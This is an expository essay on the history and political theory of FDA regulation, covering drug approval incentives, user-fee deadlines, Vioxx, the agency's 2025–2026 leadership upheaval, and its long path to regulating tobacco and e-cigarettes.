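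Phasing gave officials several chances to intervene. Before 1963 they mainly judged finished applications. Afterwards they could object to an experiment's design while it was under way, or stop it from reaching the next phase. Carpenter also stresses the forms that researchers had to complete to move between phases. Officials could often change a form without the public comment or court review that a formal regulation might face, so they could alter how companies did research by requesting another kind of data, without attracting much notice.

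The 1962 law called for "well-controlled investigations" but, according to Melnick, Congress gave little guidance on what that meant. FDA scientists took the phrase to mean randomized, double-blind trials with placebos. Such trials randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or an inactive substitute, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who got which. Parts of the drug industry had started running randomized trials before 1962, as Asterisk points out, but the FDA's demand made them hard to avoid for any company that wanted to sell drugs in the United States.

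The FDA's most important allies here were clinical pharmacologists, who study how drugs act in human patients. The agency hired them, sought their advice and insisted on the kind of research they did, which helped make their young specialty essential to drug development. Leading academics also testified for the reforms in Congress. Kelsey belonged to the new specialty, and Carpenter argues that her superiors had given her the job and backed her because she was the tough, well-trained reviewer they wanted. That reading may be a little generous to the agency. Kelsey's guests at the White House ceremony included her friend Barbara Moulton, whom Scientific American describes as an FDA whistleblower who had tried to reform the agency.

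Companies adjusted to what they expected the reviewers to think. Merck accepted the pharmacologists' approach and got relatively quick approvals, but it had to abandon many products early to keep the agency's trust. Merrell had not adopted the approach and faced much more sceptical reviews. The FDA later extended its influence to universities and hospitals by requiring them to set up review boards to protect people in experiments. About 5,000 boards eventually checked individual research plans on its behalf. The agency reviewed the boards' approvals but never their refusals, which encouraged them to be strict, and it could disqualify a board it thought too lax.

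### Whether the disasters explain the laws

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes a "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event angers the public and elected officials respond with new rules. The timing of both FDA laws fits this narrative well. The first bill had been before Congress for more than four years when people started dying from the elixir, and it passed eight months later. Kefauver's bill passed three months after the Post's story. Until those events, FDA officials' reputation with their audiences had not been enough to get either bill passed.

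The narrative explains less well why other disasters had so little effect. By 1937 Campbell could list several drugs that had killed or blinded people, and none of them had led to a law. In 1962 the facts about thalidomide were in national magazines for five months before the public reacted. The story changed in July, when it gained an American heroine and a villain in the drug industry. The mood of the time probably helped too. Warsh (2018) connects the reaction to thalidomide with fears about radioactive fallout and with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on the dangers of pesticides, which The New Yorker was then publishing in excerpts. So the disasters seem to have been necessary for the laws to pass when they did, but someone also had to make the public care and have a bill ready.

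In 1937 that was mostly the FDA and the Secretary of Agriculture. In 1962 Kefauver's staff did much of the work, and the amendments could fairly be seen as his achievement. Carpenter counts such people as the agency's allies, which makes his theory hard to test, because almost any successful bill has sponsors who agree with the agency that will enforce it. The law's content gives him some support. Kefauver had started with drug prices and marketing, but the main new requirement wrote the FDA's existing practice on effectiveness into statute. However, Congress could have told the agency to stop that practice and chose to endorse it, so the law doesn't show that officials got their way against legislators' wishes.

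*Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* presents the 1938 Act as the outcome of a five-year struggle between interest groups, which explains well why it took so long to pass. Drug companies also lobbied against Kefauver's bill. Their opposition is strong evidence that established firms did not obtain the laws for their own benefit. Some firms may have gained afterwards, since a company like Merck could afford careful trials that a small seller of patent medicines could not.

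Neither episode shows what happens when the public blames the regulator. In 1937 Campbell could truthfully say that his agency had lacked the power to prevent the deaths, and its inspectors then did an impressive job of limiting them. In 1962 the agency had just protected the country from a disaster that other governments had let happen. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA*, Carpenter said that Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was the most vivid event in building the FDA's reputation with the public. If the FDA had approved the drug, Congress might still have given it new powers, but would have had an obvious reason to give them to someone else.

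### Henry Miller's objections

Reviewers generally admired the history in *Reputation and Power* but were less sure about its theory. Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010) called the book the most detailed study of a regulatory agency ever written. Melnick thought the theory intriguing but "still somewhat underdeveloped". Henry Miller, who had worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, was much harsher in Issues in Science and Technology. He praised the scholarship but said the book gave him little insight into why regulators act as they do.

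Miller's own explanation is bureaucratic self-interest. He says he saw officials pursue new responsibilities, bigger budgets and larger organizations at the expense of patients. Carpenter's evidence counts against the part about budgets. The review boards let what Carpenter calls "a resource-poor agency" greatly expand its control over medical research by having other institutions do the work, which would be a strange choice for officials who mainly wanted a bigger budget. FDA reviewers also started judging effectiveness without a new statute to fund this work. But they were still taking on new responsibilities, as Miller would expect, so the evidence counts more against a desire for money than against a desire for control.

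Miller also argues that regulators have a lopsided incentive to be cautious. An official who approves a harmful drug creates visible victims and can lose their career over it, whereas patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug usually never find out. Carpenter partly agrees, since he describes the FDA's caution as an "aversion to reputational damage". Kelsey deserved her medal, but later reviewers could also see from it that holding a drug back could make someone a national hero, while approving a useful drug quickly was unlikely to bring similar recognition.

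Miller and Carpenter disagree about how strong this incentive is. Miller thinks it makes regulators instinctively delay or reject any unfamiliar product. Carpenter's history suggests that its strength depends on who is watching. Merck's relatively quick approvals show that officials would move faster for a company they trusted, and Whittington notes that reviews also tend to speed up when Congress or national newspapers take an interest in the drug. Delay can therefore hurt the agency too, at least when the people waiting for a drug have someone to speak for them.

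Some of Miller's complaints concern later decades, so evidence from 1937 to 1966 cannot settle them. He accuses Carpenter of condemning political interference under a Republican administration while ignoring equally bad cases under a Democratic one, and he rejects Carpenter's claim that the FDA's power has declined. He also thinks the agency's caution harms patients, a question Carpenter largely leaves alone. Melnick remarks that Carpenter wrote hundreds of pages without revealing whether he considers drug regulation excessive, insufficient or about right.

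## FDA drug review since the AIDS crisis

Approving a harmful drug usually damages a regulator more than delaying a good one because, as Henry Miller argued, the victims of delay rarely know who they are. When Miller worked at the FDA, his supervisor agreed that the evidence for a new drug was compelling but refused to sign the approval. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* reports that the supervisor worried something might go wrong later and said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly". Miller's example of a damaging approval is the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which prevented influenza but temporarily paralysed a small number of people. The press and Congress attacked everyone involved.

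A hypothetical example shows how this asymmetry affects decisions. Suppose the agency loses 9 units of reputation if it approves a harmful drug and 1 unit if it wrongly delays a good one. If p is the chance that the drug is harmful, the expected loss is 9p from approving it and 1 − p from holding it back. Approval has the smaller expected loss only when p is below 1/(9 + 1), or 10 percent. Now suppose patients' protests raise the loss from wrongful delay to 3 units. The threshold rises to 3/(9 + 3), or 25 percent. The agency would now approve a drug with a 15 percent chance of being harmful, which it would have held back before the protests.

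Because the harm to the FDA's reputation varies with the audience, officials may be too strict with one drug and too lax with another. The blog Marginal Revolution pointed out this implication of Carpenter's theory when his book appeared.

### When to stop a review

Officials can also wait and ask for more evidence, though the example treats approval as a single choice. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modelled drug review as a decision about when to stop learning. He assumes that the FDA can't undo the damage a bad approval does to its reputation, because even if it recalls the drug, observers have already concluded that it made a mistake. Waiting for the next set of trial results might prevent such a mistake, but it also delays a drug that patients and companies want now.

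In the model, the harm officials have observed in trials by time t is X(t) = μt + σz(t), where μ is the drug's true rate of harm and σz(t) is random noise. Officials start with a rough expectation about μ and revise it as data arrive. Their uncertainty about μ, expressed as a variance, starts at s and falls to 1/(1/s + t/σ²) by time t. Each further period of review reduces this uncertainty by less than the one before. If s and σ² are both 4 (invented values again), it falls from 4 to 2 in the first unit of time, but only from 0.40 to 0.36 in the tenth.

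Approving a drug gives the agency a political payoff, A. This payoff depends on how many people have the disease, how many citizens will lobby on their behalf, and whether other drugs already treat the disease. With unlimited evidence, officials would approve any drug whose harm rate, μ, was below δA, where δ is the rate at which they discount the future. If A were 50 and δ were 0.1, officials would accept a harm rate of up to 5. If patients organized and raised A to 80, officials would accept a rate of up to 8.

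Officials never have unlimited evidence, so they approve a drug when their estimate of its harm falls to a threshold that changes during the review. The threshold starts below δA, the level they would use with unlimited evidence, and rises towards it as their uncertainty shrinks. A drug that looks just good enough early in the review therefore has to wait, even if officials have no particular dislike of risk.

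Carpenter's result depends on several simplifications. He assumes that officials already know how well a drug works and learn only about its dangers, that they don't favour any company, and that they can't formally reject a drug. The last assumption is close to how the FDA worked when he wrote, since it would call a drug "not approvable" and let the company return with more data. He also assumes that companies submit drugs at a steady rate, although he concedes that a stricter agency would discourage submissions. Carpenter and Ting dropped that assumption in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, where a company knows more than the regulator and chooses how much to test before submitting. They found that when testing is short, bad products from large firms are more likely to be approved and wrongful rejections fall mainly on small firms, while the pattern reverses when testing is long.

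The 2004 model predicts that very quick approvals will be rare and that some drugs will never be approved. Drugs for well-organized patients will be approved faster, as will drugs from companies that submit often, because officials know those companies better. Up to a point, a familiar company will keep this advantage even if its safety record is worse than average. The model also predicts that the first drugs for a disease will be approved faster than later ones, even when the later ones are better.

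Large, established firms benefit from most of this, so the results could look like capture even if no firm had captured the agency. Mary Olson, in a study Carpenter cites, examined drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and found shorter reviews for companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications. Her finding fits both Carpenter's model and the capture account, and Carpenter already knew of it when he built the model. The prediction about patients is a better test because it concerns an audience outside the industry.

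### AIDS activists and the cost of delay

AIDS activists made the victims of delays in drug approval visible. People with the disease were dying while experimental drugs were still in trials, and they could tell reporters what they were waiting for. In October 1988, the activist group ACT UP demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. One observer quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* said that FDA officials had been so focused on protecting the public that they "didn't realize they were protecting people to death".

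The FDA sped up its approvals of AIDS drugs in the 1980s and early 1990s. Carpenter calls this the most visible case of the agency responding to organized patients. In 1992 it issued rules for accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the basis of an early sign, such as a laboratory measurement, that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company had to confirm the benefit in later studies. In the terms of the model, officials agreed to stop the review sooner in return for a promise that learning about the drug would continue. They accepted somewhat less caution but still decided which drugs to approve.

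The pattern may extend beyond AIDS. In a 2002 statistical study, Carpenter found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the diseases they treated received more press coverage or had wealthier patient organizations. But deadlier diseases probably attract more coverage and money, and officials have good medical reasons to review drugs for them quickly. The correlation therefore can't fully separate political pressure from medical need.

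Like the activists, a council in President George H. W. Bush's White House wanted faster reviews, and it urged the FDA to try paying outsiders to review applications. From 1992 to 1994, as Miller recounts in Issues in Science and Technology, a nonprofit consultancy called Mitre reviewed five requests to change already approved applications. It reached the same conclusion as the FDA on all five, in two to four months each and for between $20,000 and $70,000. Five requests are a small test, and they are much simpler to review than a new drug. But if outsiders could do even part of the work, politicians had a possible substitute for the agency, which Carpenter thinks makes autonomy unstable. FDA officials therefore had reason to become faster whether or not the protests had moved them.

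### User fees and deadlines

Congress responded to slow drug reviews in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA would work to deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the law as a bargain between the agency, Congress and interest groups. The FDA had six months to review "priority" drugs, which offered a treatment where none was satisfactory or a significant improvement on existing ones. It had twelve months for other drugs, cut to ten in 1997, and aimed to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

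New staff may explain much of this. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) analysed 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff mattered much more than whether it came from industry or taxpayers, which counts against the common complaint that fees had bought the agency's favour. The estimate can't hold over a very wide range, since at that rate 1,000 extra people would have cut the average review time of 1991 to zero.

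The deadlines themselves affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of review. Once the six-month deadline applied, a pending priority drug was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines. For standard drugs, the likelihood peaked in the twelfth month under the first deadline and in the tenth after Congress shortened it, although the later peak was less distinct. It is hard to explain why the peaks moved with the law unless the deadlines caused them.

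It is less clear why officials cared so much about the deadlines. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter said that the main consequence of missing a single deadline was criticism, because investors, financial analysts and patient groups all started to weigh in. But repeated failure also put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, so Niskanen's budget-seeking officials would have hurried too. The nine-in-ten goal helps distinguish the motives, because officials who cared only about the money could have let the most worrying tenth of applications run late without putting the fees at risk, while those who feared criticism over each drug would have tried to finish these as well.

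Faster review may have made the FDA's decisions worse. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later. According to Relias Media's *News Briefs*, these drugs were withdrawn or given serious new warnings at four to five times the rate of other drugs. The FDA challenged the findings with its own statistics, according to CTV News, and officials and researchers continued the dispute in print.

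The 2012 study tested the pattern again on 337 new drugs from the deadline years. It adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, the number of existing drugs for that disease and the number of approvals the company had already won. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label, were 3.27 times those for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Companies also discontinued particular dosage forms of these drugs more often, but that difference could have been due to chance.

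These effects are large, but withdrawals are rare, so the last estimate must depend on a small number of drugs. A more basic objection is that officials approve the clearest cases early and spend all the available time on doubtful ones, which would make drugs approved near a deadline more dangerous even if nobody had rushed. The researchers partly answered this by comparing these drugs with ones approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed, and they still found the effects. They suspected that the harm arose because officials had too little time at the end of a review to settle warnings and plan how to manage a drug's risks. They suggested relying more on staff and less on deadlines.

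The deadlines also complicate Miller's claim that officials fear bad approvals above all. Everyone could see a missed deadline immediately, whereas the harm from a hurried approval might take years to emerge and might never be connected with the review. The concern for reputation that usually made officials cautious could therefore make them hurry.

### Vioxx and the 2007 law

Vioxx, a Merck painkiller, was one of the drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Unlike the elixir deaths of 1937 or the thalidomide disaster, this was a visible failure by the FDA, which had approved the drug and left it on the market for five years. The agency had also long trusted Merck. A regulator that learns about companies from their earlier products, as in Carpenter's model, could become too lenient with such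 a company, although one drug can't prove that this happened.

In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress gave the agency more authority over drugs already on sale. Officials had previously negotiated a label's wording with the company, but now they could order safety changes to it. They could also require companies to run further trials after approval and impose a plan for managing a drug's risks, which might restrict who could prescribe or receive the drug. Psychiatric Times mentions a central registry of patients as one such measure. Miller thinks these plans can severely limit a drug's sales.

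The law came three years after the withdrawal, probably partly because of the legislative calendar. The user-fee program expired in 2007 and Congress had to renew it, so it could add the safety provisions to a bill that the industry and the FDA both needed. The proposals also had respectable support outside the agency. In 2006 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had recommended stronger powers over marketed drugs in a report the FDA had requested. The request suggests that officials were at least open to change, but it is much weaker evidence of ambition than Wiley's or Pinchot's campaigns.

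The episode fits poorly with the reputation account. In his 2007 draft, Carpenter wrote that the FDA's reputation for protecting citizens had "waned in recent years", yet Congress enlarged the agency's powers that same year. A defender of the theory could reply that legislators doubted the agency's vigilance but still trusted its scientists, and that no other body could have done the work. In that case, the FDA's technical reputation would have mattered most. But a legislature that wanted safer drugs would also have given the job to the only agency with the necessary staff, so the law fits the theory of legislative control at least as well.

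Carpenter believed that the FDA's power had declined in these years, and blamed conservative politics, a more powerful drug industry and globalization. Miller disagreed, replying that the agency had gained legal powers and unprecedented budget increases, and was informally asking some companies to prove that a new drug was better than existing ones, which the law did not require. They may both be partly right, because an agency can gain legal powers while politicians become less willing to defer to how it uses them, a distinction that became important after 2024.

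### Staff cuts and political control in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration cut the FDA's staff and replaced most of its leaders. By July about 2,000 employees had lost their jobs in cuts overseen by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and more than 1,000 others had taken buyouts or early retirement, according to The Independent's *FDA names former pharmaceutical company executive to oversee US drug program*. The newspaper reported that the departures threatened basic work, including timely drug reviews. Peter Marks, the longtime head of the vaccine centre, left under pressure in March, as did the head of the tobacco centre in April.

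The FDA centre that reviews most drugs had at least five leaders during 2025. Patrizia Cavazzoni left in January, and her acting successor retired that summer. George Tidmarsh, a former drug company executive, took over in July and resigned in November during an investigation into whether he had used his position to pursue a personal vendetta. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer work, replaced him and filed for retirement within weeks. Fierce Biotech's *FDA names Tracy Beth Høeg, fresh from vaccine safety probe* reports that the industry had largely welcomed Pazdur. Directors of FDA centres normally stay for years or decades, which gives companies and reviewers time to learn what to expect from each other.

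The commissioner's job was no more stable. Marty Makary, a surgeon and health policy researcher, became commissioner in spring 2025 and resigned in May 2026. Kyle Diamantas, a lawyer who had run the agency's food program, became acting commissioner. President Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a White House health adviser, in August and withdrew the nomination on 16 November. Diamantas submitted his resignation, effective 4 December, and Kennedy named Sara Brenner, one of his own advisers, to replace him, according to Hindustan Times' *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA commissioner*.

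Makary's approach to evidence was inconsistent. KRWG's *FDA commissioner is set to resign after tumultuous tenure* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to run one main trial for a new drug instead of the usual two, while his agency asked some of them for additional studies. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to consider Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine because of the comparison group in one of its trials, then accepted it days later. Makary also removed longstanding warnings from some hormone treatments without consulting an advisory committee of outside experts, whom officials usually ask about such changes.

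Politics affected individual products more directly. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reports that in April 2025 Brenner, then the agency's second most senior official, told its vaccine staff to delay a decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA approved the vaccine the next month with restrictions the agency had not previously imposed. Brenner also helped oversee a priority voucher program that sped up reviews of drugs the administration favoured. Democrats and outside lawyers questioned whether the program met the agency's own legal and scientific standards.

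Several audiences lost confidence in the FDA. Drug companies wondered whether its decisions were still predictable. A series of refusals frustrated people with rare diseases. Kennedy's supporters in the Make America Healthy Again movement thought Makary was moving too slowly, and some were angry that the agency had approved updated mRNA vaccines. Opponents of abortion objected to its approval of another generic version of the abortion drug mifepristone. The FDA could hardly have satisfied all of these groups, but in earlier decades it could at least point to a consistent way of making decisions.

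The FDA's leaders also attacked its record. Makary, Høeg and the new vaccine chief, Vinay Prasad, had all criticized the agency publicly before joining it. In an internal email, Prasad wrote that Høeg had found that COVID-19 vaccines had killed children, "a fact this agency had never publicly admitted". Several outside experts said the claim needed more scrutiny. In the last step of Carpenter's chain, officials protect the belief that gave their agency its power. They are unlikely to do this when a president can appoint people who reject that belief.

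Reputation did not protect the FDA's staff or its leaders' independence. Postal officials had once defied President Theodore Roosevelt, but Makary resigned after a dispute with the White House, which had pressed him to authorize flavoured e-cigarettes. Companies still needed the FDA's permission to sell a new drug, but this doesn't show that reputation protected the agency's legal powers. An administration that wanted to speed up some products and restrict others had good reason to keep the power to approve them.

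Resistance in the Senate contributed to the withdrawal of Overton's nomination, but senators were reportedly concerned about her testimony on mifepristone and her part in Trump's vaping policies, not about defending the agency's scientific judgment.

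## The FDA and tobacco

For most of the twentieth century, FDA officials said they had no general authority over cigarettes. The Bureau of Chemistry, the FDA's predecessor, took this position in 1914, with an exception for tobacco sold with medical claims, and the FDA was still repeating it in 1988. LSU Law Center's *Reading a case closely* reproduces the Supreme Court opinions containing this history. In 1996 the agency reversed itself and issued rules for cigarettes under the 1938 Act. The Court rejected its claim of authority in 2000, and Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco by statute in 2009.

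### Why officials refused for so long

The 1938 Act defined a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". FDA officials took "intended" to mean that the seller had to make a health claim, and cigarette companies said they were selling pleasure. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health petitioned the agency to regulate cigarettes, arguing that nicotine was addictive and that people smoked to get its effects. The FDA refused, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 1980.

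Officials also worried that if the FDA did have authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them. A drug or medical device had to be safe and effective for its intended use, and no cigarette could pass that test. Commissioner Charles Edwards told Congress in 1972 that cigarettes "would have to be removed from the market". In 1964 Anthony Celebrezze, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, had given the same reason for urging Congress not to add smoking products to the Act. He thought Americans would reject a ban on cigarettes as they had rejected Prohibition.

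The FDA learned in 1977 how Congress might react to such a ban. That year the agency tried to prohibit the sweetener saccharin under a rule against food additives that cause cancer in animals. Congress postponed the ban and kept extending the delay.

Regulating cigarettes without banning them posed a different risk, because people might take the FDA's involvement as a sign that cigarettes were acceptably safe. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, later found in market research that 63 percent of the public expected FDA regulation to have this effect, according to UCSF (2005). Doctors and patients rely on FDA approval as evidence that a medicine is worth taking, so the agency had good reason not to associate itself with cigarettes.

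Congress had also blocked other agencies from regulating cigarettes. The Federal Trade Commission ordered health warnings on cigarette packs and advertisements in 1964, but Congress replaced the order with a milder warning on packs alone and barred agencies from requiring any other. After a court ruled that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes, Congress removed that power in 1976.

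The FDA's refusal therefore fits several explanations. Wilson would expect an agency to avoid a task that made it powerful enemies, and Carpenter would expect it to avoid one that risked its reputation for safety. But officials mostly cited the law and the wishes of Congress. In 1983 an assistant health secretary, Edward Brandt, testified that his department had no authority over tobacco, "nor are we seeking such authority". Given the choice officials faced, it is reasonable to infer that they were concerned about reputation, but legislative control explains their behaviour about as well.

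### Kessler's reversal

David Kessler, who served as commissioner under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, took over an FDA that he said had become "a paper tiger". The Independent's *Will the lights go out across America?* reports that inspections of food and drug plants had fallen from 36,000 to 18,000 during the 1980s, and that four employees had been convicted of taking bribes to speed up drug approvals.

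Taking on cigarettes was a risky way to rebuild the FDA's reputation. Commissioner David Kessler recalled in a 1998 Frontline interview that everyone he asked in 1991 and 1992 called it political suicide and said it would endanger the whole agency. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Smoke and Mirrors*, he also feared that tobacco would take up too much of his and his staff's time.

Kessler's staff spent two to three years preparing a three-page letter, which he sent to an anti-smoking coalition in February 1994. In it, he said the FDA would consider regulating cigarettes if it found evidence that companies intended nicotine to act as a drug. He acknowledged that applying the law strictly could mean taking most cigarettes off the market, but warned that this could have dramatic effects (Tobacco Reporter, 2024). He told his immediate superior about the letter but did not ask the White House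 for permission.

The letter changed what the FDA would accept as proof of intent. Earlier commissioners had looked for claims in advertising, while Kessler's investigators looked at what companies knew about nicotine and how they designed their products. In March 1994, Kessler told a House subcommittee in his *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes* (1994) that manufacturers might be controlling nicotine levels to create and sustain addiction. The heads of seven tobacco companies then testified under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

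Jeffrey Wigand, a former senior employee of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson who helped the investigators under the code name "Research", suggested that they check foreign patents. They found a Brazilian patent, in Portuguese, for a genetically bred tobacco plant called Y-1 with about twice the usual concentration of nicotine. One of the listed inventors led them to a small New Jersey company that had helped develop a sterile version, which competitors could not grow. An inspector searched shipping records at southeastern ports until he found an invoice showing that Brown & Williamson had brought Y-1 into the United States.

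Other evidence came from the companies' files, which showed that a Philip Morris scientist had urged executives in 1972 to think of a cigarette pack as "a storage container for a day's supply of nicotine". The FDA's own laboratory found that light cigarettes had a higher concentration of nicotine than regular ones, and Kessler could see no explanation except that manufacturers were controlling the level.

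The agency built its legal case in three steps. First, it argued that nicotine affected the body by causing addiction, calming or stimulating smokers, and controlling weight. Second, it argued that companies intended these effects because they could foresee them, customers smoked to get them, and the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver them. Third, it argued that a cigarette combined a drug with a device for delivering it, so the agency could use the Act's device rules, which were more flexible than its drug rules. The agency said these rules allowed it to restrict sales without banning cigarettes. A sudden ban would leave millions of addicted people in withdrawal and create a black market in more dangerous cigarettes.

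Kessler still needed White House clearance for a formal rule. One of his closest aides briefed Vice President Al Gore for ten minutes, and Gore took the case to Clinton. The White House ran polls, which Kessler says confirmed strong public support. Clinton announced the proposal in August 1995. Mother Jones' *Tobacco Enemy Number One* (1996) describes the election-year fight that followed with the tobacco industry, which was closely allied with the Republican leadership. According to the congressional audit office (GAO 1997), a House agriculture subcommittee had been requesting FDA documents since June 1994.

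The agency received more than 700,000 comments, the most in its history, and issued the final rule in August 1996. The rule banned sales to anyone under 18, required photo identification from customers under 27, and limited vending machines to places that excluded minors. It also restricted most print advertising to black-and-white text and stopped cigarette brands from sponsoring sporting and cultural events. The FDA had found that 82 percent of adult smokers had their first cigarette before turning 18, so it expected these limits to reduce smoking gradually as fewer children started.

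### FDA v. Brown and Williamson

Tobacco manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued the FDA in North Carolina. The trial judge upheld the agency's authority over cigarettes and its limits on sales, but rejected its limits on advertising. An appeals court ruled in 1998 that the agency had no authority over tobacco, and a divided Supreme Court agreed in 2000.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion started with the dilemma that had worried officials for decades. The FDA had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that nobody could use it safely. The Act prohibited the sale of a device that was dangerous when used according to its label. If cigarettes were devices, the agency would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws on smoking and health since 1965, all on the assumption that cigarettes would remain on sale.

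O'Connor rejected the FDA's argument that cigarettes counted as safe because banning them would do more harm than leaving them on the market. In her view, a product was safe under the Act only if its benefits to its user outweighed its risks. A toxic cancer drug could pass this test because it might save the patient, but the FDA had found no comparable benefit from smoking.

O'Connor's other main argument was that Congress's tobacco laws had effectively ratified the FDA's earlier position that it had no authority over tobacco. Congress had written those laws knowing the agency's position, and had repeatedly rejected bills to grant it authority. She added that Congress would not have handed over a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion".

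Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, first argued that nicotine met the definition of a drug because it clearly affected the body and the companies' documents showed that they intended it to. He also denied that the Act forced the FDA to choose a ban, since under its section on banned devices, officials "may" start a proceeding to ban a device. He gave an example in which unregulated smoking kills 4 people in 1,000, regulated smoking kills 1, and a ban kills 2 because smokers turn to the black market. On the majority's reading, officials would have to choose the ban even though it would kill twice as many people as regulation.

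Breyer thought the later laws proved little. Congress had failed to give the FDA authority over tobacco, but after 1995 it had also failed to pass several bills that would have taken that authority away. In 1997 it had expressly left the question open. He said the agency had changed its mind because officials now had evidence of intent that they had previously lacked.

Breyer's argument about remedies is persuasive, because it is hard to see why a health law would require the deadlier option. The majority had a stronger case on the history. For eighty years, officials had avoided a dangerous fight by denying that they had authority, and those denials helped defeat their successors. The FDA lost even though the Court accepted that it had "amply demonstrated" how serious the problem was.

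### The 2009 Tobacco Control Act

O'Connor's opinion left the decision to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), the Senate passed a bill in 2004 that would have given the FDA authority over tobacco, and the House passed similar legislation in 2008. The final version became law in June 2009 as the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*.

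The Act made the FDA the main federal regulator of tobacco. The agency could set manufacturing standards, control ingredients, reduce nicotine and tar, and require companies to disclose their research. It would also review new products and any claim that one product was less harmful than another. In its findings, Congress endorsed the 1996 restrictions on sales and advertising.

Congress withheld the powers that had caused most of the alarm. According to a summary posted on the forum QuitTrain, the FDA could not ban whole classes of product such as cigarettes, reduce nicotine to zero, require a prescription, or stop face-to-face sales in any particular type of shop. Congress also declared that the Act set no precedent for any other industry.

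A separate legal standard meant that the FDA did not have to call cigarettes safe. Before selling a new product, a company would have to show that the product would benefit the health of the population as a whole, including people who did not use tobacco. The FDA could refuse a product that halved the risk for smokers who switched to it if it also attracted enough teenagers who would otherwise never have used nicotine. Congress also worried that companies would advertise FDA approval or inspection as an endorsement, and wrote in its findings that such statements would mislead consumers.

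Fees from tobacco companies paid for the program, but they can't explain why the FDA first wanted to regulate tobacco, because Kessler had pursued regulation for years without any promise of that money. The fees matter more to Niskanen's theory that officials seek larger budgets, since such officials should welcome a duty that comes with its own funding.

According to Givel (2005), Philip Morris and major health groups supported the legislation. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes an internal company presentation from 1999, while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court, that recommended working with regulators on some scientific questions. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, used the company's documents to show that it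 saw regulation as a way to repair its public image. They warned that the law might also make people think its cigarettes were becoming safer and help protect it from lawsuits.

The largest company in the market wanted the law and may have gained from it, which is some evidence for the capture account. But the health groups wanted it too, and a company can support a law because it expects something worse without one.

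### How much reputation explains

Leadership explains the FDA's reversal better than reputation does. The 1977 petition had made much the same case as the 1996 rule, and the Surgeon General had declared nicotine addictive in 1988, yet earlier commissioners did not act. Kessler did, and the agency had the evidence of intent that its legal theory required largely because he had his investigators look for it. He also needed a president willing to back him, which is why Breyer listed a change of administration among the reasons for the new policy.

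A defender of Carpenter's theory could say that Kessler was repairing the reputation of an agency that had become ineffectual. Kessler said the evidence had persuaded him, though he was hardly neutral. The theory could have explained another refusal to regulate tobacco just as easily, since nearly everyone was warning him that the fight would endanger the agency.

Reputation played a larger role in 2009. Congress wrote that no other federal agency had the scientific expertise to carry out the whole Act. This resembles Carpenter's idea that an agency gains power when politicians have no good substitute for it. But the FDA had the same expertise in 2004, when the House rejected a similar bill. Its technical reputation helps explain why Congress chose it over the Federal Trade Commission, but not why Congress acted in 2009.

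Lawsuits and politics explain more of the timing. States had sued the industry over the cost of treating sick smokers, and Kessler thought the threat of bankruptcy made the companies negotiate in 1997. He turned down an invitation to join those talks because he "didn't want to be captured". In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies were still marketing to young people and designing cigarettes to sustain addiction. Congress cited her findings in the Act. By then the largest cigarette company had gone from opposing regulation to supporting it, and in 2009 the new administration strongly supported the bill.

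### E-cigarettes and synthetic nicotine

The 2009 Act covered cigarettes, roll-your-own tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and let the FDA add other tobacco products by rule. The agency added e-cigarettes in May 2016, according to Counter Tobacco. This expanded its authority much as Kessler had tried to do twenty years earlier, but this time Congress had authorized the expansion in advance.

The Act covered only products made or derived from tobacco, so some companies then switched to nicotine made in a laboratory to avoid regulation. This gave Congress a simple reason to expand the law, and in 2022 it extended the law to nicotine from any source.

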